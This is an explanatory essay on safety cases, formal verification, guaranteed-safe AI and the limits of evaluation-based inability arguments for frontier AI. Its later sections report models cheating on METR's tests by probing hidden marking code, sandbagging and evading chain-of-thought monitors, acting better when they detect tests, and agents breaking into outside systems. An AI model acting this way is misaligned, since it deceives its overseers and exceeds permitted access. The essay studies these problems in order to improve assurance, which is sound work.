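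Bloomfield and Rushby do not expect certainty from a deductive argument. In 2013, Rushby asked for near-mathematical reasoning from plausible premises, and their standard, which they call Natural Language Deductivism, is close to this. The inferences in such an argument are as strict as they can be, but the conclusion is still well short of certain because the premises are only plausible.

They ask for indefeasibility instead of freedom from doubt. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. A case is indefeasible when its authors have searched thoroughly for defeaters, dealt with the ones they found, and are sure that no remaining credible doubt would change the conclusion. Some doubts can remain if the authors have knowingly accepted them. The factory's first proof-based case was not indefeasible, because nobody had considered heat. If the owner had considered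 it and accepted the risk because the tank stands in a cellar, the case might have qualified.

Bloomfield and Rushby also explain how to judge whether evidence bears on a claim at all. Evidence should be more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. One measure that they describe, for a claim c and evidence e, is:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

The measure is close to 1 for strong evidence and close to 0 for evidence that is about equally likely whether the claim is true or false. Let e be the fact that the proof checker accepts the tank's proof, and let c be the claim that the network keeps the pressure at or below 10 bar in the model. The checker will almost certainly accept the proof if c is true and almost certainly not accept it if c is false. If the probability of acceptance is 0.99 when c is true and 0.0001 when c is false, the measure is about 0.9998.

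Now let c be the claim that the model allows for everything that can change the pressure. The verifier works only with the equation, so the checker is just as likely to accept the proof whether c is true or false, and the measure is exactly 0. The proof is therefore very strong evidence for one of the claims that the owner needs and no evidence for the other. The result is the same with rough judgements such as "low" and "high", which Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend over precise figures.

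### Doubts about making arguments formal

Graydon (2015), in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, doubts that assurance arguments are worth writing in formal logic. He accepts formal proofs as evidence, since engineers can sometimes prove that a program correctly implements a formal specification. But he thinks it is unclear whether a formal argument is better than an informal one, or whether any improvement justifies its cost. A formal argument could even be worse, because only people who can read formal logic could review it.

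A worker who has spent ten summers next to the tank may be the person most likely to notice that the model ignores heat. That worker could object to the sentence "nothing except gas going in or out changes the pressure", but might not understand the same claim written in symbols.

Four years later, *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), a survey of argument patterns, reported observations that confirmed and generalised Graydon's concern about whether there is enough evidence that formal arguments work in practice. It called for more studies, preferably controlled experiments. The lack of evidence puts the burden on those who want regulators to require formal arguments, but it does not show that such arguments are useless.

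Graydon's worry about the audience applies less to Assurance 2.0, which keeps its arguments in natural language. His worry about cost still applies, since every side claim needs evidence. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), engineers at the Norwegian assurance company DNV, have run into this problem. They report in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* that assurance cases for complex systems easily become too rigorous and cluttered with inessential detail. Their first rule of thumb is to use arguments for argumentation only.

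McGeorge and Glomsrud use formal analysis but keep it out of the argument. Their method gives each component a contract, which states what the component guarantees and what it assumes about its surroundings. The inlet valve might guarantee to shut within a second, assuming its power supply is steady. A formal theory then shows that the system keeps its own guarantee if every component fulfils its contract and something else guarantees each assumption. Specialists check this analysis once, and the safety case cites it as evidence. A valve expert can write the part about the valve without learning the theory. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise want engineers to develop and review theories outside the assurance case, and to use the case to argue that a theory is suitable and that they applied it properly.

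### Proofs in aviation

Aviation has official guidance on proofs as certification evidence. DO-333 is the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software. Foster and colleagues quote the supplement to show that review remains necessary. According to the quoted passage, formal methods cannot show that "derived requirements" are correctly defined, or that there is a good reason for them. Derived requirements are those that developers add during design without tracing them directly to a higher-level requirement. The passage is narrower than the general point Foster and colleagues use it to support, but it illustrates how a regulator can accept a proof while assigning part of the work to human reviewers.

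Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation*, say that civil aviation increasingly accepts formal methods as evidence, but that there are still few examples of successful use in safety-critical practice, and they aim to provide one. NASA uses a language called Copilot to write monitors, small programs that watch an aircraft in flight and warn of trouble. A compiler translates each monitor into C. Scott and colleagues built CopilotVerifier, which proves that the C program behaves as the original monitor specifies.

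They demonstrate it on a thermostat, which turns the heating on when the average of the last five temperature readings falls below 18 degrees and off when it rises above 21. The verifier first proves that the original and the C version start with the same five stored values. It then proves that if their stored values match before a step, they match after it, and that both versions send the same commands to the heating. This takes 5 small proofs for the starting state and 44 for the step. During development, the verifier also exposed bugs in Copilot, including a sign function that returned 1 for zero in the C version instead of 0.

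Like Tegmark and colleagues, Scott and colleagues separate verification from validation, and CopilotVerifier deals only with verification. If a programmer typed 81 instead of 18, CopilotVerifier would still prove that the C program turns the heating on below 81 degrees.

They also sketch how the proofs would fit into a safety case. A diagram starts with a high-level goal and breaks it down into smaller goals until it reaches the individual proofs, each with a description that a human auditor can follow. The diagram can also record what the verifier takes for granted. Scott and colleagues discuss several such assumptions:

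- Clang, the compiler that translates the C program into the form that the verifier analyses, translates it correctly.
- Crucible, the tool that analyses the translated program, represents its meaning faithfully.
- The verifier's description of the Copilot language is accurate. The developers have no robust way to test this, beyond careful engineering and manual comparison with another Copilot tool.
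- The functions that respond to a monitor's warnings, which its users write themselves, do not interfere with the monitor's memory.
- The program keeps the same meaning when users compile it for the aircraft. The verifier checks a version with the lowest optimisation settings, and users may fly a more heavily optimised one.

An auditor can question each item on this list, which is an advantage over a bare statement that the program is "verified". However, the list covers only the step from monitor to C program. A full safety case would also need an argument that the monitor checks for the right things.

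NASA's Langley Research Center has flown drones with monitors that CopilotVerifier checked. The monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal, before they happened. To justify flying the monitors, the team combined a proof with tests, even though the monitors were small programs written in a language designed for the purpose. CopilotVerifier supplied a proof that the C code was correct. Randomised tests and measuring tools supported the claim that the monitors used a limited amount of time and memory, and more randomised tests supported the claim that they would not crash. Scott and colleagues are still working on how to present the proofs in a form that auditors will accept.

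### The AI Security Institute's position

AISI has a similar view of safety cases for frontier AI models, though these are far more complex than a drone monitor. In a 2024 statement, it said it expected safety cases for AI to combine empirical, conceptual and mathematical arguments for why a safety method works. It also wanted evidence about the setting where people use the system, the harms that could follow, and the company that built it. A proof would be one of the mathematical arguments, alongside much other material.

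AISI also asks for negative evidence, such as the failure of a red team to break a safety method. That failure is weak evidence unless the red team was capable and well motivated, which the developer has to argue separately. Similarly, a checker's approval of a proof is informative about the real system only if someone has given good reasons to trust the model and the specification.

AISI took no side on whether frontier developers could use proofs at all, and listed "Is stronger verification practical?" among the questions on which researchers disagree widely. Advocates of formal or asymptotic proofs argue that nothing else will make AI safe enough. AISI noted that most frontier developers do not use proofs of this kind and that it is unclear whether these approaches can scale to frontier models. It still planned to add research on guaranteed safe AI to its collaborations on safety case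 sketches. Those collaborations already included work with two frontier AI companies and with Redwood Research on controlling models that might resist their safeguards.

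## The view that proof moves the uncertainty instead of removing it

Engineers who use a proof as one item in an assurance case still think it is worth having, but some critics of GS AI doubt that a proof achieves much. They argue that it settles the part of a safety argument that was easiest to check, while the uncertainty about the real system moves into the world model.

Ammann considers Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* and Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* the two most substantive critiques. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests programs on randomly chosen inputs and has roughly a million users. He likes formal verification and thinks a portfolio of safety research should include it, but he objects that many papers claim too much for it.

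### Threat modelling as an alternative

Hatfield-Dodds says that anyone who receives a GS AI proof still has to be convinced that the world model matches the world closely enough and that the verification is sound. He would rather developers spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing the events they fear and asking why each would or would not happen.

On the soundness of the verification, GS AI already has a good answer in the small program that checks the proof certificate.

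It is harder to establish that the model matches the world. Threat modelling would have helped the factory do this, as would Bloomfield and Rushby's side claim, by prompting someone to think of the sun. But a list of threats would not show that the network respects its limit at every reading, so the owner also needs the proof. The list is in effect a first draft of the world model, and the proof depends on that model. Hatfield-Dodds is therefore probably right about the order of work, and an owner with one spare week should spend it on the list.

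### The Mars lander

Dickson writes that proofs will hold at best for "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. He gives the example of the craft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that bugs would not make the onboard software fail, but a short circuit or a defective transistor could still have stopped the software, and the landing itself was not guaranteed.

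The example shows that existing proofs are narrow, but not that a wider proof is impossible, because the engineers set out to verify software, not a descent through an atmosphere. Ammann accepts that the systems engineers can verify today are simpler than the ones GS AI needs, and that verifying them takes a lot of work, which she expects AI tools to reduce.

Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine described in a proof is the one in front of them, with no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication, which can show that a certificate belongs to a particular system and that nobody has altered it since. She adds that people would have to trust the hardware. Authentication is only a partial answer, since a valid signature is not evidence that the hardware works.

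### Soundness without precision

Ammann's main reply is that a model can be true without being precise. Suppose a model implies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. That is correct whether the day's high is 12 or 49. Such a model is sound, meaning that everything it implies is true of the real system, even though it leaves out many other truths.

The factory's engineer used this idea when repairing the tank's model, which now covers gas between 20 and 40 degrees Celsius and has a filling limit of 9.3 bar. The model allows any temperature in that range without assigning probabilities, and it treats the workers' withdrawals the same way. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism.

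The verifier has to check the worst case, in which the network fills the tank to its limit L at 20 degrees and the gas then warms to 40. With absolute temperature as the Celsius figure plus 273, the pressure becomes:

L × (273 + 40) / (273 + 20)

With L at 9.3 bar, the result is about 9.93 bar. Workers who draw off gas can only lower this pressure. The specification therefore holds, without a weather forecast, on every day that stays within the range.

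The tank's proof needs only bounds on the starting pressure and the temperature. This largely answers Dickson's objection that a guarantee would need detailed data about initial conditions (the exact state of the world at the start), though the objection does hold for a model that predicts one exact future.

Wider bounds are more likely to be sound, but they leave less room for gas:

| Temperature range (°C) | What the range allows for | Highest filling limit, rounded down |
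|---|---|---|
| 20 to 40 | Warm days | 9.3 bar |
| 0 to 50 | A year in a mild climate | 8.4 bar |
| −20 to 60 | Harsh winters and direct sun | 7.5 bar |
| −20 to 800 | A fire beside the tank | 2.3 bar |

If the model allowed any temperature, the verifier could approve only an empty tank. A model that permits everything is sound but useless, or vacuous. A comment under Ammann's essay, apparently by Hatfield-Dodds, calls it "risible" to claim that sound, non-vacuous models are feasible. The tank is a simple counterexample, but his doubt is more reasonable for an AI system that talks to people, because nobody has a short list of quantities to bound for such a system.

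The repaired model also has a mistake. If the network fills the tank to 9.3 bar on a 10-degree night and the gas later warms to 40 degrees, the pressure reaches about 10.3 bar. An engineer worried about hot afternoons could easily forget that the lower end of the range matters too. The proof is valid and the model is imprecise in the way Ammann recommends, but the model is unsound because the true value can fall outside its range.

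### Dangerous DNA

Both critics discuss machines that make DNA to order, which someone might use to build a dangerous virus. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a sequence is safe for humans would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson argues that predicting a virus's effects would require simulating an entire human body.

Ammann replies that guaranteeing a virus cannot infect people requires much less. A verifier could check every protein in the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells to see whether the viral protein could help the virus enter the cell. Each check would model a patch of cell membrane only 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair allows entry, the virus cannot infect anyone. The test is deliberately too strict and would forbid some useful gene therapies.

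This is a good answer to the claim that only a whole-body simulation would be enough, although Ammann says the wider biosecurity system she sketches around it is beyond current capabilities. The test is sound only if those pairs of proteins cover every way into a cell, which biologists would have to establish.

Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, responded to Hatfield-Dodds's talk in a comment under Ammann's essay. He says he never proposed that a machine should work out which sequences are safe. Under his proposal, a biosafety board would approve a list, and a gatekeeper would let the machine make only the sequences on it. The proof would then be about the machine and the list, and would need no model of the human body. This moves the uncertainty to the board, which may approve a harmful sequence by mistake. That is an improvement, because biologists are better placed than a verifier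 to judge whether a sequence is safe.

### Guarantees that expire

Dickson thinks advocates of GS AI are promising failure rates of zero. Ammann and Martinez Suñe both reply that GS AI requires only a quantifiable bound on the probability of failure. Martinez Suñe, commenting on Dickson's essay, adds that the specification may itself refer to probabilities of harm. They are right about what the advocates promise, but the bound still holds only within the model.

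Dickson also expects any guarantee about the physical world to hold only for short periods. Ammann thinks short guarantees can be useful if developers keep renewing them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a fixed time, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless the verifier has approved it again.

Short periods also make it easier to build a model that is both sound and useful. Suppose a thermometer shows the tank's gas is at 22 degrees, and the engineer knows the gas cannot warm by more than 3 degrees in an hour. The network can then safely fill the tank to 9.8 bar for the next hour, whereas allowing for a whole year's range of temperatures would limit it to 8.4 bar.

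However, a series of safe hours can leave no safe option for the next one. If the sun keeps warming the full tank at 3 degrees an hour, the verifier cannot approve the third hour, because the pressure could pass 10 bar. Shutting the inlet does not help, since the gas is already inside. The owner needs a way to return the tank to safety, such as a vent, and must check at every step that it will still work.

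### Monitors and backup controllers

A runtime monitor compares what happens in the real system with what the model allows. The tank's original model left out temperature, so it implied that the pressure could never rise while the inlet was shut. If the tank is at 9.8 bar and 20 degrees, the gas has to warm by about 6 degrees before the pressure reaches 10 bar. A monitor that reacts to an unexplained rise of 0.1 bar would respond after about 3 degrees of warming, and could then open the vent even if nobody had anticipated that the sun would heat the tank.

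Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest thing to model, and the simulation approximated it with three extra springs. Nobody had a certified bound on the error, but a monitor could detect when real play departed from the simulation and switch to a backup controller. Turning a system off may be dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a self-driving car is not safe if its controller shuts down in traffic, so the backup has to be able to bring the car to a safe state.

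Pairing a monitor with a backup is the best answer to the sceptics so far, because it protects against some errors that nobody has foreseen. It works only if the error shows up in something the monitor measures, early enough for the backup to act. A tank that warms over an afternoon meets that condition, but an AI system that releases a dangerous design in a single message does not.

The commenter who is apparently Hatfield-Dodds calls monitoring an excellent idea, but says it would be "entirely pointless" for anyone who really had a guarantee. This is a fair criticism of the word "guaranteed" but less fair to the method, because a guarantee that depends on a model gives the developer a reason to watch for signs that the model is wrong. Another commenter under Ammann's essay, who works on GS AI, says that the proofs confine any error to the gaps between the model and the world and between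 the specification and the world. If so, the proofs move the uncertainty to where a monitor or a reviewer can look for it.

### How a backup plan can stay safe

Ammann's example of a system with a backup is the black-box simplex architecture. In the older simplex design, engineers prove in advance that a simple baseline controller is safe, and a decision module switches to it when a more capable advanced controller is about to cause trouble. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need for a proven baseline controller. Their design repeats five steps, which would work like this for a tank with a vent:

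1. The advanced controller, here the neural network, proposes one command, such as letting in 0.2 bar of gas.
2. The baseline controller extends that command into a plan that ends in a retreat, such as shutting the inlet and leaving the vent open for good.
3. The decision module uses a model of the tank to check that the pressure would stay within the limit forever under the whole plan. If it would, the module stores the new plan. If it would not, or if the check takes too long, the module keeps the old plan.
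4. The module carries out the first command of the stored plan and deletes it, unless only one command is left, in which case it repeats that command.
5. The tank moves to its next state, and the cycle starts again.

On a normal day the vent never opens, because each new plan replaces the last one before the retreat begins.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system is always safe if it starts with a plan that is safe forever and the decision module accepts only such plans. The proof is by induction. After the system carries out the first command of a safe plan, the rest is still safe, and the module replaces it only with another safe plan. The result holds even if both controllers are opaque, faulty or badly trained.

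They tested the design on simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards one another, with compressed neural networks as the baseline controller. When three aircraft followed the networks directly, two of them came within 175 feet of each other; anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. With the new design and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet for three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet for fifteen.

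Ammann correctly says that the advanced controller in such a design needs verification only over a short period, perhaps two steps. The decision module must still establish that the retreat is safe forever. This is easy for a car parked at the roadside or for aircraft flying apart, but harder for an AI system whose earlier actions continue to have effects after someone switches it off.

The design also makes safety depend entirely on the decision module and its model. The F-16 results do not test that model against reality, because the module ran its checks with the same simulation that stood in for the world. In a separate experiment with seven simulated robots, the module allowed for random disturbances of up to 0.02 in each component of position and velocity at every step, and took about two milliseconds to calculate everywhere the robots might go. That is sound overapproximation at a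 practical speed, but with real robots someone would have to justify the 0.02 limit. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that they assume an accurate model, but they do not consider this too strong an assumption, since traditional control theory makes it too.

### Omohundro's reversal

Omohundro thinks Hatfield-Dodds has the argument backwards. He says advocates argue that a complex system without a formal proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, and that powerful AI will probably find and exploit every weakness in it. They conclude that any method that works against powerful AI must use proofs. They do not claim that formal verification makes safety easy.

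Even if Omohundro is right that safety requires a proof, that does not answer the sceptics' objection about world models, which is that a proof is not enough. His claim is also too strong for systems that face no intelligent opponent, since a mechanical relief valve can protect a tank for decades without a formal proof.

The argument about opponents is stronger, but an opponent also makes errors in the model more dangerous, because a capable AI system might search for gaps in the model, which sunlight does not do. Ammann, like Dalrymple, relies on problems with a single correct answer to limit an AI system that hides messages in its answers. If the answer is proved unique, the system can convey at most one bit of information, by answering or declining to answer. A commenter replies that the system could also send signals through its response time or energy use. The proof of uniqueness would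 still be correct, but the model behind it leaves out time and energy, much as the tank's model left out heat.

Omohundro accepts that proofs about security need a model of the attacker. Proofs about software are enough if the attacker can use only the intended digital channels, but protection against physical attacks also needs a model of the device. He adds that every engineering discipline already simplifies the world to design for it. Chip makers, for example, follow design rules that give strong guarantees that their chips will behave as intended.

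### How anyone would know that a model is sound

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formal test for a sound model. When the model starts from a description of any real state, it must allow for whatever state the real system reaches one step later, described in the model's terms. Proving that a model passes this test requires a mathematical description of how the real system moves, which is another model.

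Their most ambitious answer is to use fundamental physics as that description. They argue that the best current theories are completely accurate in some domains, and that a specification can require the system to stay inside those domains. But they accept that perfect physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that scientists have to infer from data. So a weaker form of Dickson's point about initial conditions still holds, because someone has to measure enough of the world to justify the bounds, even if the measurements don't have to be exact.

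Another possibility is to learn the model from data and measure how far it is from the real system. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites research on world models whose error can be measured, and proposes agents that detect and correct departures from their specifications as they work. An engineer could widen the model by the measured error, though an error measured in winter may not hold in July. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns against inferring a world model's safety from its predictive accuracy alone, because errors elsewhere, such as in observation, memory or planning, can also lead to unsafe decisions. Average accuracy is also a poor guide to soundness. A model that predicts the tank's pressure to within 0.01 bar on 364 days of the year is unsound if on the remaining day the pressure goes higher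 than the model allows.

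## What evaluation-based safety cases leave unverified

Sceptics of GS AI ask how anyone would know that a world model matches the world. Most AI developers face a similar question because they rely on tests, which also have to match the world. They usually use these tests to support an inability argument, which holds that the system is safe because it could not cause the harm in question even without safeguards. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote this argument out in full for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. AISI, where several of them worked, presented the template as one that developers could use for some of the models of the time.

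### The inability template

The main claim is that an AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if its developer releases it. The developer supports this claim in four steps:

1. The developer lists risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a kind of attack and a target. In the main example, a technical person who is not a security expert uses the AI model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
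2. The developer chooses proxy tasks, which stand in for the real attack. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver looks for a string of characters hidden in a practice system. These are easy to mark, because the solver either finds the string or does not.
3. The developer works out how people at different levels of skill score on the tasks, and sets a threshold. With the AI model's help, the non-expert must not do as well as a cybersecurity apprentice, who is at the next level up.
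4. The developer runs the tests, with the AI model working alone or helping a person, and the scores stay below the threshold.

Each step depends on an assumption that the test scores do not check:

| Step | Assumption | Support that Goemans and colleagues suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the risks | The list leaves out nothing serious | Research by outside authorities, outside review |
| Choosing the tasks | A model that fails the tasks would also fail at a real attack | Experiments with people of known skill, expert judgement |
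| Scoring the model | The testers drew out everything the model can do | Records of the testers' efforts, audits, further training of the model |
| Applying the scores | Conditions after release will resemble the test | Expert advice on how to set up the tests, monitoring after release |

Goemans and colleagues write most of these assumptions into the argument as side claims, much as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. They give no evidence for three side claims: that their two categories of cyberattack cover every possible attack, that they have covered every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks, and that they have named every main reason testers might miss a capability. They say such questions of completeness are perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases. Buhl and colleagues sketch a similar argument and likewise do not claim it would be sufficient or sound.

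### Whether the list of risks is complete

The template divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. Goemans and colleagues treat the completeness of this division as a matter of logic, since every attack is one or the other. This guarantees only that an attack nobody has thought of counts as novel. Nobody can write a test for such an attack, so the developer has to support the claim about novel attacks in other ways. The template suggests monitoring after release, a policy for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline.

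This evidence is about how quickly the developer would react, and does not show that the model lacks any ability. Goemans and colleagues accept that the harm might come too fast for the developer to react, and that a developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. A developer also cannot withdraw a model that it has published for anyone to copy.

For conventional attacks, the developer can concentrate on the easiest ones, because a model that cannot help with those probably cannot help with harder ones. This is sensible, but the ranking of attacks by difficulty comes from experience with human attackers. The developer would need some evidence that the same ranking holds for an AI model, which may find a step easy that people find hard.

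The template also concentrates on AI models that help human attackers. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues described attacks by AI systems acting on their own as speculative and left them for later research. Less than two years later, in July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) taking a cyber test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human attacker had asked them to, and the break-in happened before anyone had to decide about a release.

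### Whether the tasks stand for the real thing

A proxy task is useful only if success at it correlates with success at a real attack. Experiments can help establish this, but study participants may be less determined than real attackers. Goemans and colleagues add that testers under commercial pressure might choose tasks the model is bad at. The scores might also not reflect the effect of combining several skills.

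Tests that understate a model's capabilities are a bigger problem for an inability argument than tests that overstate them. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a set of exercises in turning known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the material in training, so it wrote a new version with 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, so a developer who overlooks it might delay a safe model, which is a much smaller mistake than releasing a dangerous one.

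Cheating is harder to deal with. METR, an independent AI testing organisation, measures a model's "50 percent time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than for any other public model it had run in the same set-up. In some cases, the model hid code in its intermediate answers to find out what the secret marking tests contained. The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts:

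| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The usual rule, under which a model that breaks into the marking system fails the task, makes sense if the question is whether the model can do the work. It would make less sense in a cyber inability argument, because breaking in is itself a kind of hacking, and the developer would be treating a display of the dangerous skill as evidence that the model lacks it.

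METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. The conclusion may well be right, but METR based it on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, not on the test it had set out to run. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### How much a clean record shows

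Even if the tasks are good proxies and nobody cheats, a developer can learn only a limited amount from a run of tests with no bad results.

If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance equal to 5 percent. If the true failure rate were any higher, the testers would have seen at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time. Solving for p:

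(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a self-driving car has driven a million miles without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is at most about 3 per million miles. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Dalrymple and colleagues say only that the rate is "probably" below 1 per million miles. The confidence level for that bound is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent.

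The amount of testing grows quickly as the claim becomes stricter:

| Claim, at 95 percent confidence | Failure-free testing required |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 failure in 100 trials | 300 trials |
| Less than 1 failure in a million miles | 3 million miles |
| Less than 1 failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

A common target for the most critical aircraft systems is one failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued in 1993 that testing alone could not show that software meets such a target. Testing a thousand copies day and night would still take about 340 years, and it would have to start again after any change to the software.

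The same arithmetic applies to an inability argument, except that it bounds the model's success rate instead of the system's failure rate. Suppose an AI model attempts 40 hacking tasks and solves none. The upper bound on its success rate is then about 7 percent. At that rate, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has about a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A model that fails all 40 tasks could therefore still be very useful to an attacker who keeps trying.

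Even that bound is probably too optimistic, because the trials are rarely independent. The model might fail all 40 tasks because it lacks one tool, and solve many of them once it has that tool. The calculation also assumes that testers draw tasks at random from the attacks that matter, but they choose them deliberately.

Goemans and colleagues avoid a numerical threshold for the top claim. They think nobody can yet evaluate such a threshold reliably for frontier AI, and that using a number would make the safety case look more rigorous than the tests can justify.

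### Whether the testers drew out full capability

A test score shows that a model can do at least that well, but an inability argument requires an upper limit on how well the model could ever do. To infer that limit from the score, the developer has to argue that the testers drew out everything the model is capable of.

Goemans and colleagues discuss two reasons a test may underestimate a model's abilities. First, testers may not try hard enough to bring those abilities out. Better instructions, extra software tools and further training can all raise a model's score dramatically. Under the template, testers should keep improving their methods until more effort brings little gain. Second, the model may be sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, perhaps to avoid being shut down.

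The template guards against sandbagging mainly by training the model further on examples of the task done well. A model hiding an ability would find it hard to keep its score down throughout this training. But the examples might not suit the model, or the training might not carry over to new cases. A hostile state may also have better examples than the testers, such as a secret collection of security flaws.

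In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the leading models were very unlikely to be able to sandbag. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra in September, reports that Astra can sandbag without detection in adversarial tests, where OpenAI pushes the model to evade its monitors. The monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Astra controls what it writes there better than GPT-5.6 Sol does, and is less likely to include anything incriminating.

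OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade the monitors. Other tests suggest that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules. This is somewhat reassuring, but it concerns what the model tends to do. Once a model can fake a low score, the score alone cannot show that the model lacks an ability. Evaluators also need reasons to think that the model was not inclined to fake it.

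If a model scores far below the threshold, the testers can miss a good deal without changing the conclusion. This margin for error shrinks as models become more capable, so the argument is weakest for the models that people have most reason to worry about. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* calls the argument good for systems with low enough capabilities, but warns that confidence in it should fall as scores approach the threshold.

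### Whether deployment resembles the test

A model may also behave differently in real use than it did in testing. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, tested a way to train models not to scheme (secretly pursue aims their developers did not intend). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the method cut the risk of scheming from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. But OpenAI and Apollo also found that the models often reasoned about whether they were being tested, and misbehaved less when they believed they were.

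Suppose a model misbehaves on 10 percent of the tasks it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1 percent, but the rate in actual use will be 10 percent. The improvement in the 2025 study may be real, but the test scores alone are not enough to determine how much of it would carry over to actual use.

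METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment. METR found the model's open cheating reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, a clean result is weak evidence when a well-behaved model and a secretive one are both likely to produce it. METR adds that testing a finished model from outside cannot establish which kind it is, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

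Tests can fail to resemble real use for simpler reasons. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company gave some staff access to a model trained to work on long tasks, and the model failed in new ways that earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added monitoring before restoring limited use. The new tests should catch those failures next time, but OpenAI learned what to test for only by using the model.

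### When the model has the capability

An inability argument no longer works once the model has the dangerous capability in question. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of such capability. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and it needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes to severe harm, and it also needs adequate safeguards during development.

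OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyberattacks in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. An inability argument requires the developer to rule the ability out, so the argument had already failed by then. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. In expert assessments, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when someone opened a web page.

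The case for releasing Astra depends on its safeguards instead. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did.

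These are large improvements, but they are test results and depend on the same kinds of assumption as the inability template. The tests may not cover every trick, and attackers can keep trying, though OpenAI has further filters and monitors behind the refusals. Astra's perfect record in the tempting tasks is also less informative if the model can detect that they are tests.

The new case also needs its own inability claim. The AI Security Institute expects arguments about safeguards to still depend on some claims about what a system cannot do. Here, one such claim would be that Astra cannot get past its monitors, but OpenAI found that it sometimes can when told to try. OpenAI therefore has to rely partly on Astra's training, which it regards as the main protection, with monitoring as a further layer.

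Evaluations showed that the old argument no longer held, and they helped to stop a release later that month. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes an OpenAI manager saying that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in tests of honesty and of staying within its permitted tasks. A bad result is usually much stronger evidence than a good one, because one clear demonstration can prove that a model has an ability, but repeated failures can't prove that it lacks one.

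### The criticism that the cases come too late

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. In other industries, engineers start a safety case when development begins and update it until the system goes out of use. The cases AI researchers have sketched mostly try to justify a finished model. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and test flights are only one step in the argument.

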